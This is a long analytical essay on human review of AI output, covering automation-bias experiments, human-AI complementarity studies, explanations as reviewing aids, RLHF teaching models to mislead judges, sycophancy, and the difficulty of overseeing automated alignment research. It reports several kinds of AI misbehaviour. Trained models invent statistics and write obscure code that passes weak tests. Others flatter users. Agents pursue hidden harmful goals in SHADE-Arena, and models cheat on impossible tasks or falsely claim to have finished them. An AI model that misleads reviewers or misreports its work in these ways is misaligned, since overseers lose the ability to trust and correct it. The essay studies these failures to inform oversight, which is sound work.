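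"Surrender" is too strong a word for some of this. In the first experiment, people working alone got more than half of the answers wrong, and most of those wrong answers were probably the tempting one. Many participants who appeared to follow the chatbot would therefore have made the same mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it is still substantial, especially since many participants never opened the chatbot.

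The wrong advice also always matched the answer that comes to mind first. Wharton Executive Education suggests that using AI suppresses the sense that something doesn't add up, but the experiments didn't measure that sense, and these wrong answers were unlikely to provoke it. The experiments show that people accept errors that feel right, but they provide little evidence about how people treat an answer that seems odd.

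Other features make it hard to apply the percentages to ordinary work. The puzzles were short, and the model was an older one instructed to make mistakes. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) criticises the standard puzzles as overused, so some people may remember the answers, although Shaw and Nave used adapted versions. Participants also had no particular reason to expect so many errors. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time, following it without thinking would have been a good strategy, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible.

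The paper is a preprint, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which also occurs when the advice is wrong and people have a reason to be accurate.

### What a friendly tone does

Yazan and colleagues studied a more realistic task, in which people could search the web or ask another AI. They asked 199 participants six factual questions with four options each. A chatbot's answer to each question appeared automatically, and three of the six answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages participants visited.

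Some participants saw a neutral chatbot, and the others saw a warm one that gave the same information but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to continue. Tone had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answer. But when the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it, with a wide margin of error.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth made people more likely to agree with wrong answers, but the estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have made people more inclined to agree in general, raising both *a* and *b*. It had no clear effect on how many questions they got right, perhaps because someone who rejected a wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

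Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of those considered it a bad sign. Those who didn't mention it may not have noticed its influence. Anyone who judges an answer by feel can be swayed in this way by something unrelated to whether the answer is right.

### Intuition as an alarm

Intuition can also be useful as a prompt to check an answer, even when it doesn't settle whether the answer is right. Sensing that something is off takes almost no extra effort, since it happens while the person is reading anyway.

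Suppose an agent prepares 100 reports, 80 of them right. The director feels uneasy about 12 of the 20 wrong reports and 8 of the 80 right ones. The table compares four ways of responding, assuming that a proper check is always correct and that the director discards any report that fails it.

| What the director does | Proper checks | Right reports accepted | Wrong reports accepted | Share of accepted reports that are right |
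|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Rejects whatever feels wrong | 0 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Checks whatever feels wrong | 20 | 80 | 8 | 91% |
| Checks 20 reports at random | 20 | 80 | 16 | 83% |

If the director rejected every report that caused unease, eight good reports would be lost. Using the unease only to decide which reports to check keeps those eight and requires 20 checks. These checks catch three times as many errors as 20 random checks would, but only because the director feels uneasy more often about wrong reports than about right ones.

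The best evidence that experts have this ability comes from outside AI. Kahneman and Klein consider the ability to recognise an unusual situation a mark of real expertise. Some physicians, for instance, notice that a case doesn't fit any familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. They can see that a search is worthwhile without knowing what is wrong. Kahneman and Klein also explain why people can be good at this but poor at judging their own confidence. Experts notice an anomaly by comparing the situation with patterns they have learned. To know whether an intuition is sound, they would have to know where it came from, and people have little insight into that.

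The evidence that intuition can reliably judge AI outputs is weaker. Most participants in Yazan and colleagues' study mentioned intuition as a reason for checking, such as an answer that "sounded wrong". But in the browser records, whether people checked had no detectable link to whether the chatbot was wrong. Checking was mostly a habit, with 82 participants visiting ordinary websites for every question and 63 never doing so. Any checks they made out of unease were no better at finding errors than the random checks in the table.

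This is what Kahneman and Klein's conditions would predict. The questions were obscure, and the researchers chose wrong answers that were common in search results. One question asked which country has the most forest per person, and the wrong answer was French Guiana, which has more forest per person than any country but is a French territory. Few people have the experience to find that answer odd. A geographer might, but the study didn't compare experts with other participants.

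Doubt about the chatbot was also a poor guide to whether its answer was wrong. Participants who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot were more likely to reject its wrong answers, but also its right ones, and they were slightly less accurate overall. They rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have rated a question as too difficult because they had already found a mistake.

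A feeling that an answer is wrong also needs to be followed by a good check. In this study, visiting more ordinary websites was not associated with better answers. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better, although they may have differed in other ways. Some participants who trusted chatbots preferred to question the same chatbot further, which is a weak check if the chatbot keeps relying on the same misleading source.

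Even when intuition works well as an alarm, it misses some errors. The director in the example felt nothing unusual about eight of the wrong reports. If they accept reports because nothing feels wrong, they are using intuition as a verdict again. Checking a few reports that seem fine would catch some of these errors and give the director the feedback they need to learn how reliable their sense of unease is.

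## How well people catch AI mistakes in experiments

The puzzles Shaw and Nave used show how readily people accept bad advice, but not whether an organisation would do better with a human reviewer. To test that, researchers compare the scores of an AI alone, people alone, and people working with the AI on the same tasks. They call it complementarity when the joint score is the highest.

### What people have to add

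People can improve on an AI's answers only where the AI is wrong. To do so, they have to be right in some of those cases, and somebody has to know which cases to give them.

Suppose an agent answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a person could answer 10 of the other 20. If someone gave the person exactly those 10, the joint score would be 90. In practice, they might give the person 20 questions that look difficult, including 5 that only the person can answer and 5 that only the agent can answer. The person then corrects 5 mistakes and introduces 5 new ones, so the score stays at 80.

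In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,886 questions from nine existing collections. The questions covered graduate-level science, logic puzzles, long stories, obscure facts, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. More than 420 people recruited through Prolific took part, and three to five answered each question. GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

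They left out one collection of 300 questions because the model got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the rest to develop rules for combining the answers and tested the rules on the remaining 952 questions. The model scored 68.9% on these, while a majority vote among the human participants scored 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. These figures imply roughly the following split.

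| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 41% | 28% |
| **AI wrong** | 9% | 22% |

If someone could always tell whose answer to use, the joint score would be about 78%. The best rule that Xu and colleagues found scored 69.3%, four more correct answers out of 952 than the model alone. They estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size, so it can't distinguish a very small benefit from none.

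### Choosing which cases to hand over

The rules relied on the model's confidence. With each answer, the model estimated how likely it was to be right. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that answers with a confidence of 70%, for example, would be right about 70% of the time. The simplest rule kept the model's answer if its confidence was above a threshold and otherwise used the people's answer. The rules kept the model's answer for at least 93% of questions.

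One reason is that people's majority vote was no more accurate than the model, even where the model's confidence was lowest. On the 122 test questions with the lowest model confidence in their collections, the model scored 37.7% and the majority vote 35.2%. Handing all of these questions to people would have slightly lowered the joint score.

Google DeepMind researchers had more success with a narrower task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, collected quotations and judged whether each sentence was accurate. It checked every sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of checks that gave the most common verdict. Rishub Jain led both projects, so opposing views between rival groups don't explain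 the different results.

| | Xu and colleagues, mixed tasks | Jain and colleagues, fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 49.9% | 80.6% |
| AI on its least confident cases | 37.7% | 60.5% |
| People on the same cases | 35.2% | 71.3% |
| AI and unassisted people combined | 69.3% | 89.3% |

The AI fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower for 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. People were almost 11 points more accurate than the AI on these sentences, which accounts for the whole improvement from 87.7% to 89.3%. The AI was more accurate overall, but its accuracy fell more than people's did on the difficult sentences, and its confidence was low where this happened.

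The reported improvement may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on. A range of nearby thresholds also gave some improvement, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on using exactly 62%.

On the conversations about deception that Xu and colleagues included, the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time. Adjusting the confidence scores can't fix this, because they contain almost no information about which answers are right.

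People and the model seemed to detect different kinds of deception. In one collection, an AI tutor had a hidden goal, such as persuading the user to click a suspicious link. People caught attempts at social manipulation that the model missed, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address. The model caught technical threats that people missed, such as dangerous links presented as educational resources. A delegator might therefore do better to choose between a human reviewer and the model based on the kind of threat.

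That idea still needs testing on new conversations, because the researchers found the pattern by reading a small number of disagreements afterwards. In another collection, SHADE-Arena, an agent sometimes secretly carried out a harmful task alongside its normal work. People judged only 42.2% of these cases correctly and the model 57.8%. Always answering "suspicious" would have been right about 67% of the time, since 71 of the 106 cases involved deception. People and the model disagreed on 60% of the cases, which Xu and colleagues consider a great opportunity for complementarity, but two poor judges can disagree often even when combining their judgements would help little.

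The study also provides little evidence about experts, because its participants were members of the public. An organic chemist would presumably do better on the chemistry questions. Participants could search the web and even consult other AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI alone, so their scores don't measure unaided human ability. GPT-5-mini was not the strongest model available at the time. A stronger one would make fewer mistakes for people to correct, but it might also indicate its uncertainty more usefully.

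### What to show the reviewer

People who can't improve on the AI unaided might do better if they see some of its work. For the low-confidence questions, Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct answers. On questions the model had answered correctly by itself, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the model had got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. On these questions, people adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time. That isn't quite a false acceptance rate, because the second suggestion was sometimes right when the main answer was wrong. The difference between the two improvements is also uncertain with so few questions.

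Suggestions seemed to help most when they made an answer easier to check. Someone who missed a detail in a long story can go back and look for it after reading a suggestion that mentions it. But on tedious questions, such as deeply nested logical expressions, a wrong suggestion could lead people to skip work they would otherwise have done correctly. People also tended to favour the first suggestion when the second was right.

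Another method divided each question into smaller ones. The model answered those where its confidence was high, people answered the rest, and the model combined the results. On questions that required looking up several separate facts, this raised the majority vote's score from 45% to 55%, compared with 30% for the model alone. The apparent improvement on long stories is hardly evidence of human judgement, because the model passed only 0.5% of the smaller questions to people and the resulting score of 62.5% was the same as the model's own.

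On the deception tasks, the method got all 17 test cases wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model divided the task into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. It dropped the question of whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a reviewer could have answered all ten correctly without noticing the problem.

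Jain and colleagues compared different kinds of help more systematically by splitting participants into ten groups. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's work. Accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences clearly improved only when participants saw search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence.

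When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided, so the evidence did no detectable harm. In the earlier formula for the value of a review, *a*/*b* would rise from about 1.9 to 2.2.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to between 84% and 86% when the AI was right, but lowered it significantly below that of unaided participants when the AI was wrong. The two effects largely cancelled out. Showing arguments for both verdicts avoided the harm but did not help, perhaps because the text was so long that participants ignored it.

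The combined system scored 91.3% when reviewers were shown evidence, up from 89.3% when they were unaided. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the 91.3% used ratings from a later round that was open to people who had already taken part. In another round after that, unaided participants had improved so much that the combined system scored 90.3% with their ratings. By then, showing evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy.

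A reviewing tool bought because it helps new staff might therefore hinder them a few months later. Evidence may still help experienced reviewers in other settings, since the participants had practised one kind of task and could already search the web themselves.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a similar choice at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw three passages that a search program had selected, and the third saw an AI-written explanation.

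The table includes estimates of *a* and *b*, which follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates if exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% | 89% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% | 91% |
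| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% | 79% |

The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but they made different kinds of mistakes. People who saw passages rejected more correct answers, while those who saw explanations accepted about three times as many wrong ones. Because most answers were correct, people could accept nearly all of them and still score fairly well. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy and speed might choose the explanations, even though about a fifth of the answers people accepted would be wrong.

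The explanations also increased people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers, although they didn't trust the explanations themselves more than the other groups trusted the passages or articles. All three groups were about equally confident in their own judgements, so their confidence didn't show that one group was missing more errors.

The test put explanations at a disadvantage, though. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer it received. Although it sometimes objected anyway, explanations from a model that was free to disagree might have exposed more errors.

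A few passages may be enough to check where a study took place, but not to judge a list of recommendations drawn from an entire article. For lists and summaries, people given the whole article were significantly more accurate than those given AI explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than those given passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Measuring whether an explanation helps

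Most models now produce an explanation with every answer, so it would be useful to know which explanations help readers find errors. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure they call error verifiability. They first ask whether a reader would judge an answer correctly without its explanation, which gives four groups:

- right answers that the reader would accept;
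- right answers that the reader would reject;
- wrong answers that the reader would reject;
- wrong answers that the reader would accept.

They then show the explanation and calculate the share of correct judgements in each group. The score is the plain average,

*v* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4.

If an explanation persuades readers to accept every answer, they judge all the right answers correctly and all the wrong ones incorrectly. Their score is then (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, even if 90% of the answers were right and readers misjudged only the other 10%. Because the score gives each group equal weight, readers who can't spot errors don't score well just because the model is usually right.

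Zhu and colleagues tested explanations on 19 undergraduates, using 40 answers to competition-level mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgements out of roughly 150 in each condition, so it could easily be chance. The students may have gained little because they could work through the problems themselves.

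The larger experiments used language models in place of human readers. The models agreed moderately with the students, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about people.

Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability scores, mainly because readers struggled to identify those models' wrong answers. A strong model avoids the obvious mistakes, so its remaining ones may be harder to spot even if its explanations are no worse than a weaker model's. Either way, a better model raises *p*, the share of answers that are right, but the reviewer may also accept a larger share of its errors.

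Rewriting explanations in simpler language or numbered steps didn't reliably help. In mathematics, a model helped by comparing the explanation with several other attempts at the same problem and pointing out where they disagreed. For factual questions, a stronger model helped by checking each claim and marking the doubtful ones. Both methods gave the reader new information. This fits the fact-checking experiments, in which quotations helped people more than the AI's conclusions did.

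### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

If new information helps, a reviewer with time to look for it should do better still. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, seemed encouraging. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they couldn't judge unaided. In the study, people who discussed difficult questions with a language model answered more accurately than either people or the model alone. Some participants said they had cross-examined the model or asked it for specific information.

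Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, checked the transcripts to see whether this questioning explained the result. In 399 attempts to answer factual questions from the MMLU benchmark, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, of which 49 are right. The joint score is 79. The model alone would score 70 if it also got 70% of the first 30 right, so the teamwork looks successful. But the person has accepted all 21 of the model's mistakes on the questions they couldn't answer. On questions so hard that the person knows none of the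 answers, the joint score would fall to the model's own.

The transcripts don't prove that people did this. Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, so questioning the model could have helped even though longer conversations had worse results. The pattern also didn't appear for questions about long stories, which participants didn't have time to read in full. The reanalysis does show that a high joint score alone doesn't establish that people can recognise a model's errors.

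In a stricter test, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each of two options was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. The researchers had told them that the model was usually but not always right.

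GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants scored 74% after doing research, or 73% if GPT-4 had also given them a list of research suggestions. They would have scored at least as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer without research.

The research helped people slightly in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence in GPT-4 rose even when it was wrong, but less than when it was right. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

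Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. That is plausible, but growing more confident isn't always a bias. If someone finds no mistake after a search that would usually reveal one, the answer is more likely to be right. People go wrong when they draw the same conclusion from a search that would probably have missed a mistake. Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting, so the experiment can't show how much better they would have done by researching the question first.

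Subject experts reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it had got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Someone could follow most of them carefully, find nothing wrong and become more confident without good reason.

### When experts judge the work

Few of the people in these experiments knew much about the subjects they were judging. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) is a rare exception. Agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected the resulting research in both cases.

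Someone who has already worked on a question is about as well placed as anyone to judge an answer, because they are likely to know which results would be surprising and which shortcuts would undermine the conclusion. The two cases show that agents can complete a study's technical work without producing research that such a person accepts. A reviewer who checked only whether the code ran could have missed this.

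Two rejections are too few to show how reliably experts catch bad research, though. An expert who accepted half of all bad work would still reject two bad pieces in a row a quarter of the time. The rejections also don't show how often experts reject good work, since someone who rejected everything would have given the same two verdicts. The original authors might also have favoured their own approach to the question. To measure *a* and *b*, researchers would need experts to judge many pieces of sound and flawed work without knowing which came from an AI. They would also need an independent way to establish which pieces were sound, but for open-ended research the best available standard is often the opinion of other experts.

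## What happens when an AI is trained to win human approval

A reviewer who catches 70% of an agent's mistakes this year may catch a much smaller share next year, even if neither the reviewer nor the task has changed. This can happen when developers train the next version of the agent on reviewers' verdicts, because the training changes which mistakes the agent makes.

### Which errors survive training

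Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, affects a model's errors in three steps:

1. Training makes an output more likely if reviewers accept it and less likely if they reject it.
2. Reviewers reject the errors they notice, so the model makes fewer errors of that kind.
3. Reviewers accept the errors they miss. These outputs earn the same reward as right ones, so training does nothing to remove them.

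Suppose reviewers accept 90% of correct sales reports, 10% of reports with an obvious error and 80% of reports with a subtle one. Fixing an obvious error raises the chance of acceptance by 80 points, while fixing a subtle one raises it by only 10. Training an agent to win acceptance therefore discourages obvious errors much more strongly than subtle ones. But an agent that turns an obvious error into a subtle one still gains 70 points, almost as much as for fixing it, and hiding the error may be easier.

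The table shows two possible results of this training. In the middle column, training fixes 20 of the agent's 30 obvious errors. In the last column, it fixes 10 and turns another 10 into subtle errors.

| Out of 100 reports | Before training | 20 errors fixed | 10 fixed, 10 made subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong, obvious error | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong, subtle error | 10 | 10 | 20 |
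| Accepted in total | 65 | 81 | 80 |
| Wrong but accepted | 11 | 9 | 17 |
| False acceptance rate *b* | 28% | 45% | 57% |
| Accepted reports that are right | 83% | 89% | 79% |

Accuracy and the false acceptance rate both rise in both cases. In the middle column, the delegator benefits because fewer bad reports get through. The false acceptance rate rises there only because the errors that reviewers used to catch are gone. In the last column, the agent makes fewer mistakes than before training, but the reports that people accept are less reliable. Developers who track only approval would see it rise to 81% or 80% and could hardly tell the two cases apart.

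### An experiment with human judges

Researchers can test whether training hides errors by comparing a model's mistakes on the same questions before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

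They trained the question-answering model in two separate runs, one with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated reviewers. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

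People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For question answering, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide and could read the passage. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | False acceptance rate *b* |
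|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The figures for *b* cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the disappearance of easy errors can't explain the rise. Each question had only one wrong option, so people were more willing to accept the same wrong answer when the trained model argued for it.

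Wen and colleagues compared the model's outputs before and after training. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the reviewer cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

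The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so reviewers had to rely more on their own tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests. The version from before training passed 58.3%, and its errors were easier to spot. Reviewers put slightly more effort into the trained model's programs, spending longer on them and writing more tests.

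When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

### A dispute about the set-up

Other researchers who tried to build on this study concluded that bugs had produced much of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. GPT-4o judged that in almost nine cases out of ten, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the questions. The reward model didn't see the passage. With so little information, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

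Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both it and the question-answering model the full passage. They also switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts and had it reason before choosing an answer. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

The missing text may not explain the whole difference. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the newer model or the revised instructions must have mattered too. They also didn't repeat the part with human judges, and they retrained the model in only one of the three settings. They found milder problems in programming. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answer length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

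In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate reviewers who have no time to check a long article. They added that training software often shortens text this way and that they never rewarded deception directly.

Hurried reviewers are realistic, but that doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should also lack the passage. The original paper called its method standard and didn't mention the missing text. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to commercial models. Both sets of results are still consistent with the three steps above. Training mainly improved persuasion when the reward had no access to the facts, but giving correct answers was the better way to earn the reward when it did.

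Chandna and colleagues consider the general mechanism clearly true in theory, and say it has already occurred in products trained on user feedback.

### Agreement and warmth

People may also approve of an error because they like it. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes earlier research which found that human raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on these preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. A reviewer may easily approve a single compliment, but the pattern became obvious once many people were using the model.

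Training a model to sound pleasant can make it less accurate even if the training doesn't use anyone's approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 exchanges from real conversations, making the tone warmer but keeping the content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the warmer replies.

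All the models became less reliable on questions with known answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points, although the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. When the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad.

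Retraining alone didn't cause this. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, the models made anywhere from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The warm models, apart from the smallest, scored about the same as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

Yazan and colleagues found that people were more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers when it was warm. If both findings hold for the same system, warmth lowers *p*, the share of answers that are right, and raises *b*. Neither study measured both effects. If users prefer warm replies, training for approval would tend to make a model warmer, which might reduce its accuracy.

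### Research that is hard to supervise

Many of these errors could have been caught with more time or a better reward. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider tasks where that may not be enough. Their May 2026 paper examines a plan to have AI agents do more and more alignment research, with each generation helping to show that the next is safe. They fear that the agents could produce a safety assessment that is convincing but wrong.

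This could happen even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. The argument has six steps:

1. The research has to produce an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming. The estimate must be accurate as well as low.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean releasing the system where it could do serious harm and seeing what it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what these imply.
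3. Human judgement of such questions is systematically flawed. Some errors will therefore pass review, whether people or AI systems made them.
4. Errors in AI research will be harder to catch than errors in human research.
5. In most fields, later work corrects mistakes. In this case, people might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.
6. Agents therefore have to do this work reliably the first time, and training them on human approval can't ensure that they will.

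Bowkis and colleagues support step 3 with the example of the aether, an invisible medium through which light supposedly travelled. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The example shows that a whole field can misjudge a question, but experiments and theory eventually corrected this mistake, so the argument depends heavily on step 5.

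The main reason for step 4 is that training for human approval selects for errors that reviewers miss. Agents might also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, because no human colleague would make them. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it was being tested. A reviewer could easily recognise that mistake once someone mentioned it. Other clues may be too subtle for a person to see, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small details of style.

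Some arguments may also be impossible for people to follow, perhaps because they use concepts that no human has developed. A reviewer would then have to either reject the work, as in the earlier example of unreadable programs, or accept it on trust. Rejecting it would be the safe choice, but the rejected solution might be the one that safety requires. Agents can also produce much more research than people can, leaving reviewers less time for each piece.

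Step 4 is still mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of its attempts. So models do sometimes present bad work as good, but the testers could count the false claims because they knew the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

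### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent writing ten papers, each with evidence that the next system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make a strong case. But they might all rely on the same theory of how agents behave, perhaps without anyone having noticed.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking that the system is as likely to be scheming as not, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would bring the chance of scheming down to about 0.1%. Now suppose that the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the papers would then be worthless, leaving the chance of scheming at 50%. The overall chance is

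0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%, which is fifty times higher. Another ten papers based on the same assumption would hardly reduce it. A reviewer who checks the papers one at a time could approve all ten correctly and still be far too confident about the system.

This can happen with human research too, since people in a field often share methods and beliefs. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI because many copies of one model have the same training. If they learned from the same reward model, they may also share its blind spots. Basing the assessment on a few important papers would leave fewer connections to check, but if an agent chooses those papers, the assessment depends on its judgement.

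### How good the human record is

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), an essay from the year before, is more hopeful. Carlsmith agrees that evaluation is a serious obstacle but thinks it affects some research much more than others. A lot of alignment research looks like ordinary science, in which people run experiments and check whether the results hold up, and humans have a fairly good record of evaluating such work.

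Carlsmith is less confident about what the essay calls conceptual research, which people can't settle with experiments or formal proof. People evaluate this research mostly by thinking about the argument, and experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first, so that the agents could then run a great many experiments on better ways of evaluating everything else.

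Many other fields need AI work that people can evaluate, so the commercial incentive to solve the problem will be strong. Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, because the solutions might come too late for alignment research, and mistakes in other fields may be less serious.

The essay also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who knows enough physics can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by checking its equations. Anyone else can find out who wrote it and how. Most people evaluate doctors and accountants mainly in the second way.

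When an output is too difficult to judge, evaluating the process that produced it could help, but this is harder with AI than with people. A manager often has good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, but an AI system's polite and careful manner might only reflect what earned approval in training. People would need evidence that a system which does well on work they can judge will also do well on work they can't.

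Bowkis and colleagues explain why this evidence is difficult to get. Suppose developers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They can't reliably score such designs, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests instead. It might become very good at this, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, its skill may not carry over to designing experiments. To check whether it does, the developers would have to score the agent's designs, which they can't do reliably.

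Both sides therefore accept that some of the research is hard to evaluate. They differ mainly on how far people can get with the rest. Bowkis and colleagues think that even routine experiments involve many small judgements, such as which behaviour to look for, how to construct the test and how to interpret the results. An experiment can give the same result every time and still not measure what its designers think it measures.

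### Ten failures that benchmarks could measure

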